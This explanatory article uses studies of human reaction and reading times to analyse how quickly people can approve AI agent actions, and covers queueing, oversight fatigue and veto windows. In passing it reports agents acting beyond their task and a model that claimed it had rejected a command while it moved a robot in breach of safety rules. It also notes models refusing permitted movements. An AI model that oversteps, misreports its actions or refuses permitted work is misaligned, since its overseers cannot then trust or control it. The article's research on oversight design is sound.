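If the person has to move a mouse pointer to a button, Fitts's law gives the time this takes. The psychologist Paul Fitts developed it in the 1950s by applying Shannon's measure of information to movement. Designers usually write it as

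MT = a + b log₂(D/W + 1)

MT is the movement time, D is the distance to the centre of the target, and W is the target's width. The constants a and b depend on the person and the device. The logarithm is the difficulty of the movement in bits. A button 100 pixels wide and 700 pixels away has a difficulty of log₂(700/100 + 1) = log₂ 8, or 3 bits.

Researchers often compare devices by throughput, the difficulty of a movement divided by the time it takes. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second for a mouse, so a 3-bit movement takes about 0.5 to 0.6 seconds. Doubling the button's width reduces the difficulty to 2.2 bits and saves less than 0.2 seconds.

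The device can matter much more than the size of the button. Brainfingers, the brain–computer interface in the same study, had a throughput of 0.3 to 0.5 bits per second, so the same movement takes 6 to 9 seconds. A deadline that gives mouse users plenty of time could exclude someone who depends on a device like this.

### Judging, and a check on the sums

The time for judgement is the least certain part of the total. The 1.35 seconds in the table is what Stuart Card, Thomas Moran and Allen Newell allowed for a practised user to prepare mentally for one step of a routine task. It may be enough to confirm that a request matches a familiar rule. Recalling an unfamiliar rule or looking up a figure elsewhere takes longer, and there is no general upper limit.

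Card, Moran and Newell developed the Model Human Processor, which *Interactive Inference* (2025) describes as a set of heuristics for predicting how people perform simple computer tasks. It models a person as three processors, each with its own typical cycle time: 100 ms for perception, 70 ms for thought and 70 ms for movement.

A simple reaction needs one cycle of each, or 240 ms. Matching a signal to a remembered one takes a second cycle of thought, which brings the total to 310 ms. Deciding which category a signal belongs to takes four cycles of thought:

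100 + (4 × 70) + 70 = 450 ms

This falls within the 350 to 550 ms range for a yes-or-no choice. In the model, each eye movement during reading takes 230 ms. At one word per movement, 40 words take 9.2 seconds, close to the 10.1 seconds from measured reading speeds.

The agreement shows that the sums are reasonable, but it is not independent evidence, because Card, Moran and Newell based their cycle times on the same kinds of experiment. The cycle times also have wide ranges, so the model's total for a simple reaction runs from 105 ms with the fastest cycles to 470 ms with the slowest.

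### How long people take to approve the actions of AI agents

AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks such as sending email, editing files or running commands. Many request a person's approval before they act, and several recent experiments have measured how long people take to respond.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 actions each. Half the actions broke the user's instructions. In one example, the user has said an auditor may receive only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and later asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems harmless to anyone who does not know what the file contains.

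Each volunteer used one of four versions of the prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Median time | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 16.3 s | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| Exact details of the action | 23.4 s | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 38.6 s | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 33.2 s | 24.2% | 85.8% |

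People who saw more information took longer and approved fewer unsafe actions. This resembles the speed-accuracy trade-off, but more time alone would not always have helped. The short description left out much of the evidence, so people could not have learned what was in the file by thinking for another 20 seconds.

Organising the facts around the consequence of the action reduced the median time by about five seconds. It may also have prevented some unsafe approvals. The estimated difference from the full log was 7.9 percentage points, but the true difference could plausibly be zero. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe actions.

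People decided faster in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). The participants, who did not work in the software industry, supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. The 34 people who had to approve or block every action spent 142 seconds on all 18, or about 8 seconds per action, and blocked 59.6 per cent of the excessive ones. By the calculations above, 8 seconds is enough to read about 24 words, judge them and click.

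For another 44 people, a language model automatically approved eight routine actions, leaving ten for them to review. They spent 120 seconds in total, or 12 seconds per prompt. Removing eight prompts saved only 22 seconds, which suggests that people spend less than 3 seconds on a routine request, though this estimate is rough because it compares different people. This group blocked 53.9 per cent of the excessive actions, so seeing fewer prompts and spending longer on each did not make them noticeably better at refusing.

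Checking a finished task takes minutes. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues asked 12 employees of a large technology company to judge whether an agent had correctly answered questions after searching the web. With the standard record of the agent's steps, they took an average of 233 seconds and were right 73 per cent of the time. With a redesigned display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they took 221 seconds and were right 77 per cent of the time.

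With only 12 people, these differences could easily be due to chance. One drawback of the redesigned display was that people were more confident when they accepted an incorrect answer, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6 with the standard record. Participants might have taken longer without the soft limit of five minutes per task.

### What happens when dangerous requests are rare

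In these experiments, between a third and a half of the actions or answers were bad. Most ordinary approval requests are safe, so people have less reason to read them carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of the permission prompts in Claude Code, the company's programming agent.

Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them that it was about approvals. One prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command, and 13.6 per cent of testers refused it. About 17 per cent refused when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

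Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with its own automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake would matter less to them than in their own projects. But the drop from 17 to 5 per cent occurred within the same study, and it suggests that people pay less attention as prompts accumulate. Anthropic gives no decision times, so the results do not show how long the testers spent on the prompts.

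A long delay before an approval does not prove that the person was reading. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) analysed 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As the 400 reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22 per cent fewer comments on individual lines. The changes they reviewed stayed about the same size, but reviews took much longer to arrive, probably because the code spent more time waiting for a reviewer.

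*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, found that 61 per cent of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents involving agents were no more careful than the others.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that banks check whether approvals are genuine by logging how long they take and how often reviewers edit or refuse what the agent proposes. Banks would also occasionally insert a harmless but incorrect action to see whether the reviewer catches it. Given how fast people can read, a two-second approval of a long, unfamiliar request is strong evidence that nobody read it. A 30-second approval is only weak evidence that somebody did, so inserting incorrect actions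 is the better test.

### Ten bits per second

People who answer one request after another are also limited in how quickly they can use information. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits per second. They base this on how many different things a person could do in a given time, counting only the differences that matter to the task.

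Their main example is a skilled typist copying a text at 120 words per minute. At five characters per word, that is ten characters per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, which gives

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Meister told The Transmitter that the typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second. That corresponds to about 10 bits, because log₂ 1,000 is about 10.

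Typing might be slow only because fingers are slow, so Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks that separate perception from movement. In one contest, people study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so its state carries 65 bits. A champion studied it for 5.5 seconds, which is 11.8 bits per second. Their survey of other activities gives a wider range:

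| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 |
| Choice reactions | About 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Recognising objects | 30 to 50 |
| Speaking | 39 |

The highest of these rates is about ten times the lowest, so 10 bits per second is only a rough average. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, consider such estimates accurate to about an order of magnitude. That is precise enough for Zheng and Meister's purpose, which is to explain why behaviour carries so much less information than the senses take in. They put the sensory rate at about a billion bits per second, so even if the rate of behaviour were 100 bits per second, the sensory rate would be about ten million times higher.

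Estimates vary partly because researchers count different things. According to *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025), speech carries about 39 bits per second if one counts its sounds but about 13 if one counts its words. Other experiments give lower rates than Zheng and Meister's. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (2016), Wu, Dufford and colleagues varied how uncertain the signals were and how long people saw them, and estimated that cognitive control, which selects and prioritises information, handles only about 3 to 4 bits per second.

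Another objection is that people do much more than they consciously decide. According to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but thought that including unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, adds that all the estimates come from people acting through their bodies, so they do not rule out that the brain forms plans faster than people can act on them. Both objections matter much less for approvals than for theories of the brain, because an approval requires a conscious decision and a visible answer.

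Information rates also have a more basic limitation. *Information Theory and Cognition* points out that information theory deals with whole sets of possible messages, while research on cognition is usually about one particular message. For example, a person deciding whether to delete a file cares about that file, not the average request.

The rate of 10 bits per second does not give the minimum time for an approval. A yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit, which would take 0.1 seconds at that rate, less than a simple reaction takes. A 40-word request carries about 200 bits if counted the way Zheng and Meister count for a typist. Reading it would take 20 seconds at that rate, twice the actual time. The estimate is more useful as a warning that people will use only a small part of a detailed log, however much of it fits on the screen.

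### Waiting for the previous request

When several agents send requests, some must wait while the person handles an earlier one. A short wait also occurs in the laboratory, where people respond late to a second signal if they are still selecting their response to the first. With written requests, the wait can be much longer than the decision.

Suppose that requests arrive at random, that one person answers them in order, and that each takes the same time s. The load ρ is s divided by the average interval between arrivals, which is the fraction of the time the person is busy. A standard result from queueing theory, a special case of the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, gives the average wait before the person starts on a request:

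W = ρs/(2(1 − ρ))

If each request takes 12 seconds and one arrives every 15 seconds on average, the load is 12/15 = 0.8. The average wait is then (0.8 × 12)/(2 × 0.2) = 24 seconds. Adding the 12 seconds the person spends on the request, the answer comes an average of 36 seconds after the request arrives.

| Average interval between requests | Load | Average wait | Average time until the answer |
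|---|---|---|---|
| 60 s | 0.20 | 1.5 s | 13.5 s |
| 24 s | 0.50 | 6 s | 18 s |
| 15 s | 0.80 | 24 s | 36 s |
| 13 s | 0.92 | 72 s | 84 s |

The wait grows quickly because a busy person has little spare time to catch up after several requests arrive close together. If requests arrive every 12 seconds or less on average, the queue tends to keep growing.

The formula can underestimate the wait for two reasons. People take longer over some requests than others, and a slow decision delays every request behind it. If the standard deviation of the handling time is as large as its mean, the average wait doubles, from 24 to 48 seconds in the example. Requests may also arrive in bursts. If five reach a free person at the same time, the last one waits 48 seconds, even if no others arrive for an hour.

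Careful checking makes the problem much worse. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision with the full log took 38.6 seconds. A person who needed that long for every request could answer about 93 an hour, working without a break. If a request arrived every 15 seconds, or 240 an hour, almost 150 would still be waiting at the end of the first hour.

A person in this position can let the queue grow, spend less time on each request or stop reviewing some of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that many users stop reviewing and turn on a mode that allows every action, because otherwise they would have to answer hundreds of prompts per session. Answering 300 prompts at 12 seconds each takes an hour.

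### What design can shorten

Choice reaction time accounts for only about 0.4 of the 12 seconds a 40-word request takes. Neither reaction time nor reading speed can be changed much, but designers can shorten the request. Cutting it from 40 to 20 words saves 5 seconds, about 30 times as much as doubling the width of the button. The total saving can be larger when requests queue. If the handling time falls from 12 to 7 seconds and requests still arrive every 15 seconds, the average wait in the queue falls from 24 to about 3 seconds.

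Shortening an approval prompt helps only if the remaining words describe what the action will do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that prompts asking "Allow this action?" with no context leave people guessing, while the raw text of a command is usually useful only to technical users. A short command can also run a long script. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* points out that approving "python3 setup.py" permits everything in that file. The prompt takes a second to read, but an informed decision requires reading the file or trusting whoever wrote it.

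Designers can also reduce the number of approvals by asking once for a whole plan. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests, according to Anthropic. They may read plans more carefully, but people can also reject a plan because they would prefer a different approach. Asking less often does not always save time. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found in an experiment with 48 people that confirming the agent's work at intermediate points cut task completion time by 13.54 per cent, probably because people caught mistakes before the agent built on them.

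Standing rules, which people write in advance, could remove many prompts. In the experiment with the simulated day, 35 people set rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. For 81 per cent of the rules they chose "ask", which postponed the decision. Including the time to write the rules, they spent 129 seconds, not reliably less than the 142 seconds spent by people who reviewed every action. They also blocked only about 40 per cent of the excessive actions, compared with 60 per cent for those who reviewed every action. A rule saves time only when it makes the decision in advance, and the four categories may have been too broad for people to do that.

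Finally, a system can show a request before the action is due, so that the person can read it while the agent does other work. The decision takes just as long, but the action may not have to wait for it. If the agent changes the action after the person has read the request, for example by changing the recipient or the file, the person has to check it again.

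## When machines act faster than a person can answer

A person's minimum response time ranges from about 0.2 seconds for a simple reaction to about 12 seconds for a 40-word request. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) cites a response time of 2 to 3 ms for programs that trade shares, about a hundredth of the time a person needs for a simple reaction. Other machines, including many AI agents, take longer to complete one action than a person takes to make a simple choice.

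### Price jumps shorter than a reaction

Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, searched share prices from January 2006 to February 2011 for brief crashes and spikes. They counted a crash when a price ticked down at least ten times before ticking up and fell by more than 0.8 per cent, all in under 1.5 seconds. A spike was the same movement upwards. They found 18,520 events, or about 14 per trading day. In one crash, a share lost 14 per cent of its price in 25 ms. The final version of the paper appeared in 2013 as *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*.

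The researchers used two figures for the human limit. A chess grandmaster takes about 650 ms to realise that the king is in checkmate, and an ordinary person, such as a motorist, takes about a second to notice a danger and act on it. They based these figures on a 1995 book about chess players' thinking and a 2009 report on how people respond to delays in control systems.

Johnson and colleagues then looked at the sizes of the events. Events that lasted longer than a second followed a power law, in which each doubling of size makes an event rarer by the same factor. The power law no longer fit well when shorter events were included, and the change began at about 650 ms for crashes and 950 ms for spikes. They concluded that people drop out of the market at these durations and only programs remain.

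Their model explains why prices might jump in a market of trading programs. Each trader remembers the last m price movements and picks from 2^(m+1) possible strategies. Fast programs have to be simple, so their m is small. With m = 3, there are only 16 strategies, so in a market of 100 traders about six use each one. Traders who share a strategy buy or sell at the same moment, which moves the price abruptly. With m = 9, there are 1,024 strategies, so few of the 100 traders use the same one.

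People can react faster than the 650 ms threshold. In the New Zealand letter test they averaged 550 ms, including the button press, so a trader who had already decided to sell on any sharp fall could probably respond in under 650 ms. A trader who first wanted to know why the price was falling would need many seconds. The match between the crash data and the grandmaster's time is therefore weak evidence that people stop responding at exactly that point, although nobody could have responded during a crash that lasted 25 ms.

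### Whether the programs were reacting to each other

People cannot respond during an event that is shorter than their reaction time, but they may still have caused it, because one large order can move a price many times in a few milliseconds. Johnson and colleagues accepted that other explanations might fit their data, and that deciding between them might require knowing who made each trade.

Golub and colleagues examined 5,140 of these events from four especially volatile months in 2008 and 2010. The events lasted 413 ms on average. The researchers traced 68 per cent of them to the intermarket sweep order, which trades at one exchange even when another offers a better price. US rules required the sender to take the best displayed price at every other exchange first, but did not protect offers at the next-best prices.

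For example, suppose exchanges A and B each have a buyer for 100 shares at $10.00. B also has buyers for 1,000 more at $9.99, while A has only a few more buyers, at prices down to $9.80. Someone who sells 1,000 shares through A has to sell 100 to the best buyer at B, but can then sell the rest at A. The price at A drops by 2 per cent, although buyers at B would have paid $9.99.

Golub and colleagues blame the market's rules for most of the crashes, a cause Johnson and colleagues had thought unlikely. The two groups agree that fast traders were probably responsible, since ordinary investors could not send the orders involved.

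A more recent study also casts doubt on the idea that programs set each other off. In *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) counted 526 events among 100 heavily traded US shares in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. Much of the increase came from a single day in January 2021, when American Airlines shares had 444 events during a short squeeze, a rush to buy by people who had bet on a fall. The gap between the best buying and selling prices tended to widen before an event, which suggests that standing orders had become scarce. Henrichs and colleagues think this shortage explains the events better than rapid reactions do, and that it then matters little whether a person or a program sends the order that moves the price.

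The better-supported explanation is thin markets and the rules for routing orders. For approvals, the duration matters more than the cause, because a person asked to approve each trade during such an event would answer after the event had ended.

### A robot that stops by itself

*How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus, 2026) describes the protective measures in ISO 10218-2:2025, an international standard for industrial robot installations. The robot slows down when a person approaches and stops, without anyone's approval, when the distance falls below a minimum.

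Suppose the minimum distance is 50 cm, as in that study, and a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second. If the control system responds in 10 ms, the person covers 1.6 cm before the robot starts to brake. If the robot instead relies on a supervisor with a finger on a stop button, who needs 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and press, the person covers 64 cm, more than the whole minimum distance.

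Engineers still decide when the robot should stop, but they do so well in advance, when they choose the distance at which an approach triggers a stop. They can do this because stopping is usually the safe response, whatever the reason for the approach. Restarting the robot may not be safe, but it can wait until someone has checked.

### One step of a computer attack and the whole attack

Figures for the speed of computer attacks often describe a single step. In some attacks, one group breaks in and hands its access to another. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of investigations by Google's security consultancy, Mandiant, reports that the median time from break-in to hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's software during the break-in. The second group needs longer than 22 seconds to finish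 its attack, though, and the pattern appeared in only 9 per cent of the 2025 investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

Another common measure is breakout time, the period between an intruder's first access and their move to a second system. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) puts the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes, 65 per cent faster than in 2024. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds. *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (Salivio, 2026) reports that the attackers in one intrusion began copying data out within four minutes.

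Whole operations take much longer. Kutscher gives a median dwell time (the time intruders spend in a network before detection) of 14 days across all investigations and 122 days for espionage. A typical intrusion therefore goes unnoticed for far longer than an approval could take, but approval time starts to matter once software detects an intruder within seconds.

AI can now carry out a long attack from start to finish. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, and estimates that people would need 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. A real attacker would not ask for approval, but a company testing its own defences this way could have a person approve all 32 steps in about six and a half minutes, at 12 seconds each. That would add little to a 20-hour job but a lot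 if the model needs only a few minutes.

### Agents that are slower than a person

Many AI agents are slow compared with human reaction times in the laboratory. Bajrami and colleagues gave language models scripted commands for a humanoid robot, together with simulated sensor readings. Before moving the robot, a model had to check the camera, the battery and the distance to the nearest person. The median time per command was 4.4 seconds for GPT-4o-mini, 4.9 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Depending on the model, 95 per cent of commands finished within 8.5 to 13 seconds.

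These models ran on remote servers, and their times include network delays and all the sensor checks. A small model running on a local computer needed only 1.26 seconds, which is still more than twice as long as people took in the letter test, though the models had more to do. Other models and equipment would give different times, but a language model is not necessarily faster than a person.

People who run agents often do not need them to be fast. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed developers of agents already in use or on trial. Of the 53 who answered a question about speed, 66 per cent could accept responses that took minutes or longer, and 17 per cent had set no limit. Of the 20 systems discussed in interviews, only five needed to respond in real time, including voice agents that have to keep up with a conversation. Others prepared requests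 to medical insurers or helped engineers sort through faults, and some ran in hourly or overnight batches. Developers said that agents taking minutes were still about ten times faster than people doing the same work.

The survey dates from 2025, and many respondents came from the researchers' own professional networks, so the percentages may not hold for agents in general. They do show that a 12-second approval would fit comfortably within the delay many users already accept. Of the systems surveyed, 68 per cent take at most ten steps before a person intervenes.

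### The argument against approving every action

The argument that human limits make it impossible for people to approve each action combines two claims. The first is that approval always comes too late if an action is useful only within a certain time and a considered answer takes longer. The second is that machines can produce requests faster than people can answer them.

Delay rules out human approval for a trade that must happen within 3 ms or a robot that must stop within 10 ms, because no training or screen design could make a considered answer that fast. It is not a reason to skip approval when an agent prepares an insurance form overnight.

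*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that agents produce intermediate actions and outputs faster than users can meaningfully review them, and that repeated prompts lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. It also argues that relying on automation erodes the skills people need to notice mistakes. More staff could handle the number of requests, but would not by themselves solve the fatigue or the loss of skills.

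A single agent that stops after each request cannot send requests faster than its supervisor answers them. If the agent needs 5 seconds per action and the supervisor needs 12 seconds to approve each one, 100 actions take about 28 minutes instead of 8. The supervisor can approve every action, but spends 70 per cent of that time answering prompts. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the delay matters and how many bad actions the supervisor would catch.

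### Letting the action wait

The simplest solution is for the machine to hold an action until someone approves it. In most office work, this causes only a short delay, but the delay matters more when an opponent keeps moving. The table shows how much of an attacker's time different kinds of approval would use up, even if software detected the break-in immediately.

| What the defence waits for | Delay | Fastest breakout (27 s) | Data theft after 4 minutes | Average breakout (29 min) |
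|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quick answer to a 40-word request | 12 s | 44% | 5% | 0.7% |
| A decision with a full log | 39 s | Too late | 16% | 2% |
| A person who needs 10 minutes to reach a screen | 10 min | Too late | Too late | 34% |
| An hourly batch, average wait | 30 min | Too late | Too late | Too late |

A defender has time to ask for approval during an average intrusion if someone is at the screen. Whether anyone is there matters more than how long that person takes to decide.

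Traders lose less by waiting when a rule makes their competitors wait too. The New York Stock Exchange used to suspend automatic trading in a share after a large price movement, usually between 1 and 5 per cent. The pause lasted from a fraction of a second to a minute or two and allowed a human market maker to find or supply more orders. It applied to everyone trading on that exchange, so nobody there could gain by skipping it. But Golub and colleagues count 13 public exchanges and more than 30 private venues in the US, so a pause on one exchange did not cover the whole market.

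Delays can also have side effects. In Gizmodo's *A new digital ecology is evolving, and humans are being left behind*, Neil Johnson compared a minimum time for trades to holding shoppers at the door on the first day of a sale and then letting them stampede. *To slow, or not to slow?* (2017) describes a case in which three bunches of delayed prices coincided with three sudden changes in trading within half a second. One example cannot show that delays generally cause instability, but it is a reason to test a delay before imposing it on many machines at once. The example has little bearing on a single agent waiting for its user.

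A network defender cannot make an attacker wait, so delaying a defensive action gives the attacker time. Usually nobody gains an advantage when an agent's email is delayed.

### Asking only about irreversible steps

A system could also act immediately when someone can undo the action later, and ask for approval only when no one can. For instance, it could disconnect a suspicious laptop from the network but wait for a person before erasing it. Disconnecting the laptop cuts off a real intruder within seconds, and if the alarm was false, the owner loses some working time. This suits a defender well, because the quickest countermeasures are often easy to undo.

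It is hard to decide which actions count as reversible. Someone can reconnect a hospital's server in a minute, but cannot undo the harm to a patient whose records were missing during that minute. An attacker can also make a reversible action permanent. A company can restore a deleted file only if it has a backup, and Kutscher reports that ransomware groups now delete backups and attack the systems that companies need for recovery.

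Harmless steps can also add up to a harmful result, as with the invoice file for the auditor. If a system asks for approval only at the last step, its request has to show what the earlier steps did, which makes the request longer.

### Permission in advance and in batches

A person can approve a rule in advance, and the machine then applies it without asking again, as with the robot's protective stop. The person can take hours to consider the rule and the machine can still act in milliseconds, so only this form of approval can keep up with the fastest attacks. Kutscher advises security teams to rewrite their response plans to treat even routine malware alerts as urgent and remove the malware before the second group becomes active.

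An automatic rule can act this fast, but it makes mistakes in cases the defender did not foresee. An opponent who learns the rule can stay just below its threshold, or trigger it deliberately so that the defence disconnects its own machines. Limiting the rule to reversible actions and having a person check the results soon afterwards reduces the damage from both.

The kind of software that applies the rule also matters. Bajrami and colleagues gave their models five exact safety rules, such as moving at no more than 30 per cent of full speed when a person was within a metre. With the full conversation history available, GPT-4o-mini broke the rules 19 times in 500 commands, Claude Haiku 4.5 four times and Gemini 2.5 Flash never. The small local model broke them 156 times. In one case, GPT-4o-mini replied that it had rejected a command while moving the robot at 50 per cent speed with a person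 0.6 metres away. Models also refused movements that the rules allowed. Bajrami and colleagues recommend that ordinary control software enforce exact limits and that language models handle instructions that are hard to measure, such as not handing someone a tool blade first.

Batches reduce the number of interruptions. If the agent that needs 5 seconds per action asks once for every ten actions, and 40 words are enough to describe them, 100 actions take about 10 minutes instead of 28. The saving shrinks if the person needs more words to understand ten actions than one. Batches also delay requests, by half an hour on average if someone reviews them every hour. That delay is harmless for overnight paperwork but longer than the average breakout time.

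The same problem can affect slower decisions. In August 2026, CrowdStrike reported that groups linked to China had exploited critical flaws within 24 hours of someone publishing a working demonstration. That is plenty of time for a person to consider a software update, but a committee that approves updates once a week will often meet too late.

### Veto windows

With a veto window, the machine announces an action, waits for a set time and then goes ahead unless someone objects. If the person is asleep, the machine will still act under a veto window but not under an approval step. Approval is therefore safer when a wrong action would do more harm than a missed one. A veto window may be better when doing nothing is more dangerous, such as when an intruder is spreading through a network.

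A veto window has to allow for the slow tail of reaction times. Suppose a supervisor has a finger on the stop button and response times like those in the earlier ex-Gaussian example, which averaged 450 ms:

| Length of the window | Objections that come too late |
|---|---|
| 450 ms | 38% |
| 750 ms | 5% |
| 1,000 ms | 1% |

Even one second is enough only if the danger is familiar and the supervisor is already watching for it. Objections are also likely to be rare, and people respond more slowly to rare signals than to common ones.

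For a written request, the window has to cover reading and judgement, which take a slow reader about 16 seconds instead of 12 for 40 words. The person also has to notice the request. If this takes 30 seconds on average and the delays follow an exponential distribution, a reader who then needs 12 seconds will answer in time on 95 per cent of occasions only if the window lasts

12 + 30 × ln 20 ≈ 102 seconds

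A 102-second window is about 6 per cent of the average breakout time but almost four times as long as the fastest. To stop the fastest attackers, the system would have to act first and let the person reverse the action.

A veto window can also be slower than an approval step. An attentive person can approve a request after 12 seconds, but with a pure veto the action waits the full 102 seconds. A button that ends the window early removes this drawback, but a person who presses it without reading gives up the time to object.

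Several windows may run at once, but one person can properly consider only one request at a time. If five agents announce actions together and each action takes 12 seconds to check, the last check ends after 60 seconds. With 20-second windows, four of the five actions would go ahead before the person had finished checking them. The system could prevent this by starting each window only when the person opens the request, but the action would then have to wait for a person again.
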